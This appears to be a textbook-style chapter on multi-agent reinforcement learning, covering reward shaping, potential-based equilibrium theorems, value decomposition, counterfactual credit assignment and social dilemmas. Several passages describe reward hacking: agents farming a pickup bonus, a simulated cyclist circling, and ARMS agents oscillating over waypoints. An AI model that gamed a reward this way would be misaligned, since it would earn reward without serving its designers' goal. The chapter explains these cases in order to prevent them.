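Researchers call a reward *sparse* if it is usually zero, for example because it comes only when the whole job is done. Sparse rewards are harder for a team to find than for a single agent. Suppose a robot gets into position by making three correct choices in a row, with five options each time. A robot that chooses at random succeeds in one attempt out of 125, on average. If the reward comes only when two such robots succeed in the same attempt, they earn it once in 15,625 attempts. Four robots earn it about once in 244 million attempts.

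*Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) simulated a factory in which agents carry items between machines, and each item needs four processing tasks. Four independent learners did not converge in 5,000 episodes when they received 5 for a finished item, minus 0.1 per step, but they did converge when they received 1 for every completed task.

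### How agents farm a bonus

Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel, which ends the episode, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for picking the parcel up. The discount factor γ is 0.99. A robot that picks up the parcel immediately and delivers it five steps later has a return of 1 + 0.99⁵ × 10, or about 10.5. A robot that keeps picking the parcel up and dropping it again collects the bonus on every second step:

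$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

The loop earns almost five times as much reward as the delivery, so a good learning algorithm will favour it. This is *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way that does not serve the designer's goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra rewards on the way to a destination, and it learned to ride in circles. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) explains that an agent gains reward by revisiting a rewarded area when leaving it carries no penalty.

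A team has more ways than a single agent to collect the same intermediate reward repeatedly. For example, if the designer doesn't reward a robot twice in a row for picking up the same parcel, two robots can still collect the reward repeatedly by taking turns.

### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to charge the robot for losing progress as well as paying it for making progress. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state is, and adds this reward whenever the state changes from s to s′:

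$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be 1 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. Picking up the parcel earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and dropping it earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1.

| Step | Event | Simple bonus, discounted | Shaping reward | Shaping reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pick up | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Drop | 0 | −1 | −0.99 |
| 2 | Pick up | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
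| 3 | Drop | 0 | −1 | −0.97 |

Each pair of shaping rewards cancels, however often the robot repeats the loop, as long as the shaping reward and the learning algorithm use the same γ. Ritz and colleagues used 1 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of their experiments. With those values, each pass through the parcel loop would gain 1 and lose only 0.95 one step later, leaving a small net gain. They acknowledge that the mismatch breaks the guarantee, but judged its practical effect in their factory negligible.

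### The equilibrium theorem

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are best for a single agent. Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), as did Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, independently, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011). Adding potential-based rewards to a Markov game does not change its set of Nash equilibria. The designer can shape the rewards of only some agents, and in the version by Lu and colleagues each agent can have its own potential.

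The proof of Devlin and Kudenko follows one agent through a fixed sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. Let $U_i$ be agent i's return from the original rewards. With shaping, its return is

$$U_i' = U_i + \gamma^N \Phi_i(s_N) - \Phi_i(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential is added when the agents enter the state and subtracted when they leave it, so the two terms cancel. If the final potential is zero, or the task never ends and discounting shrinks that term to zero, only $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot influence the starting state, so shaping changes the return of all its policies by the same amount. Its best responses to any fixed set of partners therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria.

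The shaping potential is a function of the state, unlike the potential in a Markov potential game, which is a function of the joint policy. Shaping does not change how much an agent gains by switching policies, so a Markov potential game remains one after shaping.

Lu and colleagues also prove that the potential-based form is necessary, in the limited sense that a shaping reward of any other form may change the equilibria of some game. Their construction gives one agent two routes to the same place. Suppose the bonuses on the longer route add up to 2 more than the bonus on the direct one. If the game's own reward is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the longer one, the bonuses make the agent take the longer route. Potential-based rewards add up to the same total on both routes, so they cannot change which one the agent prefers.

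A designer with one particular game in mind has more ways to modify the reward without changing the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given single-agent task.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

The theorem applies to the set of equilibria but doesn't determine which one the agents find. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game with two agents. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents then choose action a or b. They receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they differ. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky branch and matching on either action.

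Over 100 runs of 100,000 episodes, Q-learners without shaping reached the best outcome 72% of the time. A potential that rose along the path to matching increased this to 100%. A potential that favoured the mismatch reduced it to 0%, and the agents settled on the safe branch instead. They never settled on mismatching, because it is not an equilibrium. A fourth group received simple bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the start state, the risky branch and the mismatch. These bonuses made mismatching on the risky branch worth 30 − 10 = 20, compared with 10 for matching, and the agents learned to mismatch.

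The good potential also sped up learning. After 2,000 episodes, agents trained with it were more likely to play the best equilibrium than unshaped agents were at any point in training. Agents trained with the bad potential settled on the safe branch after 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 episodes to settle.

Shaping has these effects because using a fixed potential is equivalent to changing the learner's starting estimates. Devlin and Kudenko prove that a Q-learner with shaping behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial value for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s), provided both choose actions by comparing values within a state. A single Q-learner eventually corrects poor starting estimates under the usual conditions, but several learning together may not, because each adapts to what the others do in the meantime. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent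 learners tend to select the equilibrium that is less risky when partners are unpredictable, even if another gives a higher reward. Shaping can counteract or reinforce that tendency, depending on how well the potential is chosen.

According to Lu and colleagues, a good potential approximates the agent's expected return from each state at equilibrium. If the potential were exact, the immediate shaped reward would be enough to judge an action. Designers rarely know these returns, and when there are several equilibria they also have to choose one, so in practice they encode rules of thumb in the potential. In *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* (2011), Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko used potentials to encourage simulated footballers to keep a minimum distance from teammates or take on particular roles.

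### One-step games and final states

A potential that depends only on the state cannot favour one joint action over another in a one-step game. Every joint action starts in $s_0$ and ends the game, where the potential must be zero, so the shaping reward is always

$$\gamma \times 0 - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

In the climbing game, shaping with potentials that depend only on the state would subtract the same number from all nine entries, so the penalties would deter the agents as much as before. It could at most make untried actions look better or worse than tried ones. To guide the agents, the designer would need potentials that also depend on actions, or a task with intermediate states, such as gripping a box before lifting it.

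The final potential has to be zero because $\gamma^N \Phi_i(s_N)$ depends on where the agents end up. In an example from Grześ, an agent can end an episode in a state with reward 0 and potential 1,000 or one with reward 100 and potential 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with zero reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. He also shows that a large enough final potential on the mismatch in Devlin and Kudenko's game makes mismatching an equilibrium.

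The rule applies wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. A convenient way to follow the rule is to end each episode with an extra move to an empty state with zero potential, which subtracts each agent's remaining potential from its reward.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to revise a potential as they learn more about the task, or have a program do so. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), Devlin and Kudenko show that the guarantee still holds if the algorithm uses the potential each state had when the agent entered it:

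$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here t and t′ are the times when the agent entered s and s′. Suppose holding a parcel had a potential of 1 when the robot picked it up, and the designer has since raised that potential to 3. The penalty for dropping the parcel must still be 1.

One test of this used random potentials that never converged, in a version of the two-agent game where the safe branch gave a reward of 5. Agents without shaping learned the best outcome in fewer than 10% of cases. Agents with random potentials learned it more often, even when the potentials favoured the mismatch, and never settled on mismatching. The random potentials contained no useful knowledge, so the improvement must have come from the change in exploration. Better results with shaping therefore don't prove that the designer's hint was right, and a random potential is a useful control.

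### Combining potentials with difference rewards

Difference rewards help to separate one agent's contribution from the others', while potentials can guide an agent towards rewards it has not yet found. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined them in two ways:

- *Counterfactual as Potential* (CaP) keeps the team reward and uses the score without agent i as that agent's potential. It needs no knowledge of the task beyond what a difference reward needs, and it preserves the equilibria of the team reward.
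- *Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (DRiP) adds a hand-designed potential to the difference reward. It preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may differ from those of the original game in longer tasks.

The first test resembled the bar problem, with 100 agents and five sections of a beach. The best arrangement put seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth. DRiP converged up to 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone, but its potential assigned each agent to a section in almost exactly the best arrangement, so the designer had supplied most of the solution. A potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections made the final result worse than using no potential.

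CaP beat the plain team reward on the beach. It did worse than the team reward with the hand-designed potential when agents moved once per episode, and better when they moved five times. (Even the version with one move ends with a further move to an empty state, so it is not a one-step game in the sense above.)

The second test is more informative because the potential contained much less knowledge. Four agents on a grid had to observe four points near the corners, one worth five times as much as each of the others. The potential was an agent's distance from the centre, where all the agents started. On a 100 × 100 grid where 5% of actions failed, DRiP scored 196% higher than the difference reward alone. Local rewards also beat unshaped difference rewards there, probably because the agents rarely interfered with each other and the main problem was finding the points.

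Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when the designer needs the guarantee for the team reward, and DRiP otherwise. Using both at once typically did worse than difference rewards alone.

### Learning the intermediate rewards

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the hand-designed potential with a neural network that learns a reward for each observation and action. The method alternates between training the agents on the network's current rewards and updating the network. Each update takes pairs of 16-step segments from the agents' experience and adjusts the network so that the segment with more original reward also gets the higher total learned reward.

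Abboud and Gal prove that training on a learned reward preserves the equilibria if, for each agent and any fixed partners, the learned reward ranks all trajectories exactly as the original reward does. A network trained on samples can only approximate that ranking. The proof also requires a deterministic environment, because a ranking doesn't show the size of rewards. Suppose an agent can have 5 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0. It should take the 5, since the gamble averages 4.5. If the learned reward turns the 9 into 20, the ranking is the same, but the gamble now averages 10. Partners that choose actions at random create the same problem.

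The ARMS experiments used 8, 16 or 32 agents on a 20 × 20 grid with obstacles. Each agent had to reach a goal without colliding with others, and then received a new goal. The original reward was 0.01 for each waypoint an agent entered on its planned path. To make this reward sparse, the environment gave it out only every 20 steps. With 16 agents trained by IPPO, the total waypoint reward was 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with a potential based on distance, and 2,156 with ARMS.

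However, those ARMS agents reached almost no goals. The team of 16 averaged 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. Agents had learned to move back and forth over waypoints and collect the reward on every second step, just like the robot with the parcel. When Abboud and Gal increased exploration, the average rose to about eight goals per episode, though results varied widely between runs. They attribute the failure to a feedback loop in which the policy and the reward network both specialise in the same narrow behaviour. But agents already earned the original reward by moving back and forth, so even a network that copied its ranking perfectly would have preserved that incentive.

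With more exploration, teams of 32 ARMS agents had 4.3 collisions per step on unfamiliar maps, compared with 6.6 with the distance potential and 7.8 without shaping. Abboud and Gal report goals per step only for ARMS, so it is unclear whether its agents also reached more goals than the others.

### When to give up the guarantee

Potential-based shaping is the safer choice when the original reward matches what the designer wants and agents could repeat the intermediate event. But it preserves bad equilibria along with good ones. In the original lifting game, no choice of potential removes the equilibrium in which both robots hold still.

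A simple bonus can remove a robot's incentive to hold when it expects its partner to hold. If each robot receives an extra 3 whenever it lifts, lifting earns 13 and holding earns 0 when the partner lifts, while lifting earns 3 and holding earns 2 when the partner holds. Lifting is now best in both cases, and the robots will keep lifting after the designer removes the bonus. In a longer task, however, they might collect the bonus repeatedly by raising and lowering the box. Ritz and colleagues avoided this problem in their factory by removing each completed task from the item's list, so no agent can earn the same bonus twice.

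Potentials are also unsuitable for changing behaviour permanently, because their effect on the return cancels. A lasting penalty for collisions has to be part of the goal. Ritz and colleagues penalised agents for colliding, leaving the marked paths, using the wrong machine and moving during an emergency stop. Six agents trained with all the penalties from the start obeyed the emergency stop but failed to finish their items within the 50 steps allowed. When training introduced most of the penalties about halfway through, the agents finished in time and still committed few violations.

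## Letting the algorithm estimate each agent's contribution

Designers often cannot calculate a difference reward and have only a team reward and a record of every agent's actions. Several families of methods keep the team reward and have the learning algorithm estimate how much each agent contributed to it.

### Splitting the team's value into a sum

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) set out to solve the *lazy agent* problem. In their example, two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one becomes the better scorer, a shot by the other usually leads to a worse result, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. Likewise, when they trained two agents through a central controller, one did the work while the other stayed idle.

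Their method, value decomposition networks (VDN), assumes that the team's action-value function is a sum with one term per agent:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent i has observed and done so far. The algorithm adjusts all the terms together until their sum predicts the team's return. Each term depends only on its own agent's history and action, so it can learn only the part of the return that those predict. After training, every agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, and these separate choices maximise the sum.

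In the example of ten agents that each add 0 or 1 to the team reward, VDN uses all ten actions during training. When each $Q_i$ equals its agent's contribution, the sum of the $Q_i$ predicts every reward exactly, so the noise that hampers independent learners disappears.

*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as crediting each agent according to how well its state and action predict the team's return. This credit can differ from the agent's actual contribution. If two agents always act alike in the training data, VDN's sum of the agents' values fits equally well however it divides the credit between them.

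Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-player tasks in small mazes. In Fetch, the team earns 3 points when a player picks up an object and 5 when a player brings it back. The environment never indicated which player had earned the points, but each agent's learned term rose mainly before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries. Across the seven tasks, VDN did much better than independent learners and central controllers. But when Fetch had a single narrow corridor, one of the two VDN agents was still lazy unless the agents shared network weights.

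### Payoffs that do not add up

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple payoff table that no sum can represent:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 1 | 8 |

If the team's value is a sum of one term per agent, agent 1's switch from A to B must add the same amount whatever agent 2 does. In this table it adds 1 or 7, depending on agent 2's action. If all four joint actions are equally common in the data, the closest sum predicts 6.5 where the true payoff is 8. This error matters in a two-step game where agent 1 first chooses between this table and another that always pays 7. In that game, VDN learned to choose the table that pays 7.

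QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues propose, learned to get the 8. It replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the individual values and obeys one restriction:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX combines the agents' values into a team value using a mixing network with non-negative weights, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value. A second network sets those weights from the full state, so an agent's value can count for more in some situations than in others. The agents need neither network after training.

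The restriction guarantees a property that Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the *individual-global-max* (IGM) condition:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big)$$

The agents' individual best actions together form the best joint action. This lets the agents act separately and reduces the computation needed for training, because the algorithm never has to search through all the joint actions.

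QMIX can represent a payoff table exactly only if each agent ranks its own actions the same way whatever the others do. In the table above, B is always better than A, so QMIX fits it. In the lifting game, each robot does best to match its partner, so QMIX cannot fit all four payoffs, though it may still choose correctly. When Rashid and colleagues changed the 0 in their table to 2, which makes A the best reply to A, QMIX got some of the values wrong but still found the payoff of 8.

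The climbing game is harder for VDN. If the training data come from random play, the best-fitting sum ranks each agent's actions by their average reward, so both agents choose c, as ordinary independent learners do at first. Training on all agents' actions therefore does not prevent relative overgeneralisation if the value function has the wrong form.

### Representing any table with a best joint action

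Son and colleagues used a similar game to test this weakness. Two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 8 if both choose A, lose 12 if only one does, and earn 0 if neither does. After 20,000 steps of random play, VDN and QMIX both gave their highest estimates to joint actions worth 0. QMIX's estimate for each of the five combinations that include A was about −8, the average of their true payoffs.

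The limitation comes from VDN and QMIX, because individual values that satisfy the IGM condition do exist for this game. Each agent only needs to value A most. Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, learns an unrestricted joint value function and a separate sum of individual values. The sum must equal the joint value at the joint action the agents would choose, and must be no lower than the joint value everywhere else. A correction term allows for agents that see only part of the state. In the experiment, the sum was 8.00 when both agents chose A and about 6.1 when one of them switched to B, although the true payoff there is −12. Despite this overestimate, the agents still choose A, because 6.1 is below 8.

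QTRAN also did better in a hunting game with four predators, where a joint catch earned a reward of 1 and a lone catch a penalty of 1 or 1.5. Predators trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey, while those trained with one version of QTRAN learned to hunt.

QTRAN enforces its conditions only through penalties during training, so the finished values may violate them. QPLEX, by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, builds the IGM condition into the network instead. It writes the joint value as the best achievable value plus a weighted sum of individual advantages:

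$$Q_{tot} = V_{tot} + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,A_i(\mathbf{h},a_i), \qquad A_i \leq 0,\ \lambda_i > 0$$

An agent's best action has an advantage of 0 and its other actions have negative advantages, so no joint action can beat the combination of individual best actions. QPLEX can match the remaining payoffs because its weights can depend on the whole joint action. In Son and colleagues' game, suppose $V_{tot}$ is 8 and B has an advantage of −1 for each agent. If only one agent chooses B, a weight of 20 gives the payoff of 8 − 20 = −12. If both do, a weight of 4 for each agent gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0.

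A method that can represent a payoff table may still perform poorly in a large task. On 17 battles in StarCraft II, QPLEX won at least 10 percentage points more often than the other methods on average, while QTRAN did worst, despite solving the small games. Wang and colleagues suspect that QTRAN's soft penalties are the cause, because the agents collect data by following their individual best actions, which may not form a good joint action. The small games also avoided the exploration problem, because every method saw every joint action often through random play.

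### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Actor-critic methods can estimate contributions without splitting the team's value. In *counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients*, or COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, a central critic predicts the team's return Q(s, **a**) for any joint action. Agent i's credit is

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

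The subtracted term, or *baseline*, is the critic's predicted return averaged over the actions agent i's policy might choose, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Subtracting it gives a form of the Aristocrat utility that uses predicted return in place of the team score and the agent's own policy as the weights. The designer trains one critic instead of running an extra simulation for every agent.

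Suppose the two robots in the lifting game each lift half the time, so the average reward is 3. MAPPO would give both robots the same advantage, the reward minus 3. An accurate COMA critic separates them:

| Joint action | Reward | Shared advantage | COMA, robot 1 | COMA, robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lift | 10 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Only robot 1 lifts | 0 | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| Only robot 2 lifts | 0 | −3 | −5 | −1 |
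| Both hold | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

When only robot 1 lifts, COMA penalises robot 2 more, because robot 2 could have raised the reward from 0 to 10 by lifting too. But robot 1's advantage for lifting, averaged over robot 2's actions, is 2 under both methods. The advantage varies less under COMA, between −1 and 5 instead of between −3 and 7.

The averages agree because the baseline does not depend on agent i's own action. The policy update weights the gradient of $\log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ by the advantage. For a fixed state and fixed actions by the others, a baseline b contributes

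$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b\,\nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. COMA therefore leaves the expected update unchanged if the critic is accurate. It also leaves the robots' equilibria unchanged, and gives the robots positive credit for both holding still, because neither could have done better by changing only its own action. If the critic is wrong about Q, the baseline does not correct the update.

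In the original StarCraft experiments, COMA learned faster and reached better results than other multi-agent actor-critic methods. On a later set of 14 StarCraft II battles, QMIX had the highest win rate overall, and even independent Q-learners clearly beat COMA. Rashid and colleagues attribute COMA's loss to independent Q-learners to Q-learning's reuse of old experience, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of COMA's credit assignment.

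Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, avoid the learned critic when the reward function is known. They calculate an Aristocrat-style difference reward at each step and weight the policy update by the discounted sum:

$$\Delta G_t^i = \sum_{l=0}^{T} \gamma^l\, \Delta R^i_{t+l}$$

This removes the need for a critic whose target changes with the policies, but one-step differences can miss delayed effects on teammates, as in the blocked corridor example.

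### Dividing credit among groups

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, measures what an agent adds to smaller groups as well as to the whole team. It takes every order in which the agents could join the team and averages what each agent adds when it joins.

In the three-site example, with agents 1 and 2 at A and agent 3 at B, agent 3 always adds 1. Agent 1 adds 1 if it joins before agent 2 and 0 if it joins afterwards. Each case occurs in three of the six joining orders, so agents 1 and 2 each get a share of 1/2.

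| | Agent 1, at A | Agent 2, at A | Agent 3, at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The Shapley values add up to the team score of 2, and they give the agents credit for covering A, which someone has to do. But a fair division of the team score is not necessarily a good reward to learn from. If A is worth 6 and the other sites 2 each, the Shapley values are the same equal shares that kept agent 2 at A when moving to C would have raised the team score. Agent 2's difference reward, by contrast, would rise from 0 to 2 if it moved.

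Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Ten agents can join in 3,628,800 orders, but many orders share the same groups, so it is enough to know the value of each of the 2ⁿ possible groups of n agents. That means 1,024 values for ten agents and about a million for twenty, while difference rewards need only 11 values for ten agents and 21 for twenty. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Xie, 2025) notes that sampling reduces the computation but can break the symmetry of Shapley values, so that agents with equal contributions get unequal shares.

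Another idea from game theory is the *core*, the set of divisions in which every group receives at least what it could achieve by itself. The core is empty in the site example, because each agent could cover one site alone and would have to receive at least 1, but there are only 2 to share. In *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore let every group receive up to ε less than it could achieve by itself, and look for a division with a small ε. In the site example, the smallest possible ε is 1/2, and the resulting shares equal the Shapley values.

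Their method, CORA, divides the team's advantage in this way. Suppose two agents each try a new action. Agent 1's action alone would raise the expected return by 5, agent 2's alone would lower it by 5, and both together lower it by 5. A shared advantage of −5 would discourage both actions, even though agent 1's was good. CORA gives agent 1 a credit of 2.5 and agent 2 a credit of −7.5. COMA would give them 0 and −10, so it would neither discourage nor encourage agent 1's action. CORA also needs estimates for 2ⁿ groups, and approximates the solution from a random sample of them. Ji and colleagues report that CORA outperformed their baselines on small matrix games, StarCraft, simulated football and robot control.

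Zhao and Xie handle groups by changing the baseline. In their example, a warehouse robot carries a fridge with two others while also carrying a backpack by itself, so part of its reward depends on all three robots and part on it alone. A baseline can average over the possible actions of any group that includes agent i. This gives COMA's baseline when the group is agent i alone and MAPPO's when it is the whole team. Their method, MACA, uses a weighted mixture of these two and a third baseline for the agents whose actions are most closely related to agent i's in the current state. None of the three depends on agent i's own action, so subtracting the mixture leaves the expected update unchanged. MACA beat earlier methods on two sets of StarCraft battles, with larger margins on the harder tasks.

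### Learned credit against replayed credit

Win rates do not show whether a method assigns credit correctly. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) introduces FLARE, a simulator built to check the credit directly. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a move and a way to suppress the fire. The agents' choices interact. For example, an aircraft cannot drop water next to a ground crew.

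FLARE can return to any moment of a fire and replay it with different actions but the same random events. Without those shared events, random differences between the replays would obscure the effect of the actions. In one test, using separate random events for the two replays made the variance of the measured credit 934 times larger.

Moghaddasi trained teams with MAPPO on four kinds of feedback, using eight random seeds for each kind, and tested every team on the same 30 new fires. The burn score is how long each cell burned, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. The table gives the average of the middle four runs for each kind of feedback.

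| Feedback | What each agent receives | Burn score |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | Minus the burning added in that step, the same for all | 26.6% |
| Local reward | The number of cells it treats on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Replayed difference reward | The burning that its own suppression prevents in that step | 20.9% |
| Learned credit | The advantage from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. It beat the team reward by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 7.7). The local reward came second, probably falling short because it also rewards agents for treating cells that a teammate has already covered or where treatment saves nothing.

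The default rules let ground crews wet burning cells without using up water, which might have favoured a reward for immediate results. Moghaddasi retrained the teams with limited water and firelines (strips cleared to bare soil) that could start from burned ground as well as the map edge or another fireline. Burn scores were then 11.3% with the difference reward, 17.5% with the local reward and 21.2% with the team reward.

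Learned credit gave no benefit. Four of the eight policies trained with it had stopped changing because a limit on the networks' action scores had cut off their gradients. Removing the limit kept most of the policies learning, but they scored 27.3%, worse than the 26.6% for new runs with the team reward. Training the critic on replayed outcomes of actions the agents had not taken improved this to 26.9%, which was still worse than the team reward with every seed.

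Moghaddasi then audited four critics whose policies had not frozen. At eight moments per critic, the simulator replayed each agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the fire, 16 times each. The critics predicted the team's return well, with R² between 0.91 and 0.95, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 16 times as large as the credit measured by replay. With 64 replays per action and moments from earlier in the fire, the ratio was 20 to 42. More replays raise the ratio because they remove noise that makes the measured credit look larger than it is.

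A critic can predict returns accurately and still assign credit inaccurately, because one agent's action barely affects the return. One critic's return predictions were typically off by 0.012, some 80 times the typical measured credit of about 0.00014. A critic also learns only from the actions that agents took, so fitting the returns does not determine its predictions for the actions they didn't take. In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, none of the 20 actions changed the outcome in any of the 16 replays, yet the critic gave them different credit. The critics also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training.

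The near-identical rankings for such different agents are a more plausible cause of what held the agents back than the inflated credit, though the study does not prove this. MAPPO rescales advantages within each batch, so multiplying all credit by 20 would make no difference. The order of the actions matters more, but even the 256 replays per action that Moghaddasi ran for one critic were not enough to establish the correct order.

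The evidence is also limited to one simulator and one learning algorithm, and seven of the eight moments in the first audit were late in the fire. The learned-credit runs changed the critic and the advantage calculation as well as the reward. The difference reward covers only one step, so building a fireline earns no reward for the fire it stops later. Under an earlier version of the rules, a scripted strategy that could see the whole fire beat the agents trained with difference rewards in two of five scenarios. The study did not test value decomposition methods, so its results are not evidence against QMIX or QPLEX.

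### Choosing a method

The StarCraft results are more favourable to learned credit, but also to a plain team reward, and MAPPO does well with the latter. Two differences from FLARE could explain this. StarCraft's standard reward counts damage and kills as well as wins, so the team gets frequent feedback on its progress. A single attack also changes that reward noticeably, whereas wetting one cell hardly affects the outcome of a large fire.

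A plain team reward is therefore a sensible start for a small team whose reward responds quickly to each agent's actions. If learning slows as the team grows or some agents stay idle, value decomposition is a good next step, provided the agents choose from a limited set of actions and can train together. QMIX suits tasks in which an agent's best action rarely depends on what its partners do at the same moment. QPLEX is better when the best action often depends on the partners' choices, as it does when acting alone is heavily penalised.

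If the simulator can restore a saved state, replayed difference rewards are the option best supported by FLARE, and the air traffic results agree. Moghaddasi also notes that exact difference rewards had already outperformed COMA in experiments by Castellini and colleagues. Replaying requires one extra simulated step per agent. When that is too much computation for training, the designer can still replay a few saved moments to check a learned critic. If changing an agent's action has no effect on the outcome in any replay, the critic should give all of that agent's actions about the same value.

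## Setting rewards when agents have different interests

Dividing the credit for a team reward makes sense only if every agent should want the team score to rise. Agents that work for different owners, or compete for the same resources, have rewards of their own. They may then face a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two agents each cooperate or defect:

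| Rewards to agents 1 and 2 | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Both agents therefore defect and receive 1 each, although each would receive 3 if both cooperated.

Now suppose the designer trains each agent on its own payoff plus w times the other's:

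| Partner's action | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3w | 5 | w > 2/3 |
| Defects | 5w | 1 + w | w > 1/4 |

At w = 2/3, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does, and above 2/3 it is strictly better. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent's best response is to do the opposite of its partner, so the agents can settle with one cooperating and the other defecting. This raises their total payoff from 2 to 5 but leaves the cooperator with 0, less than it had before.

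Changing the weight w can change the game's equilibria, whereas potential-based shaping preserves all of them, including mutual defection. At w = 1 the agents have a common reward, so the longer versions of such games also become Markov potential games.

### Dilemmas that take many steps

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) moved social dilemmas into video games, where cooperating means following a whole policy. In its Wolfpack game, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Depending on the radius and the bonus for catching the prey together, the payoffs between learned policies could match a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt (where cooperating pays only if the partner cooperates too) or chicken (where defecting pays only if the partner cooperates).

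In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) defined a *sequential social dilemma* for any number of agents by three conditions. Agents must do better if all cooperate than if all defect. A cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Finally, an agent must do better by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (which they call fear), when many do (greed), or both.

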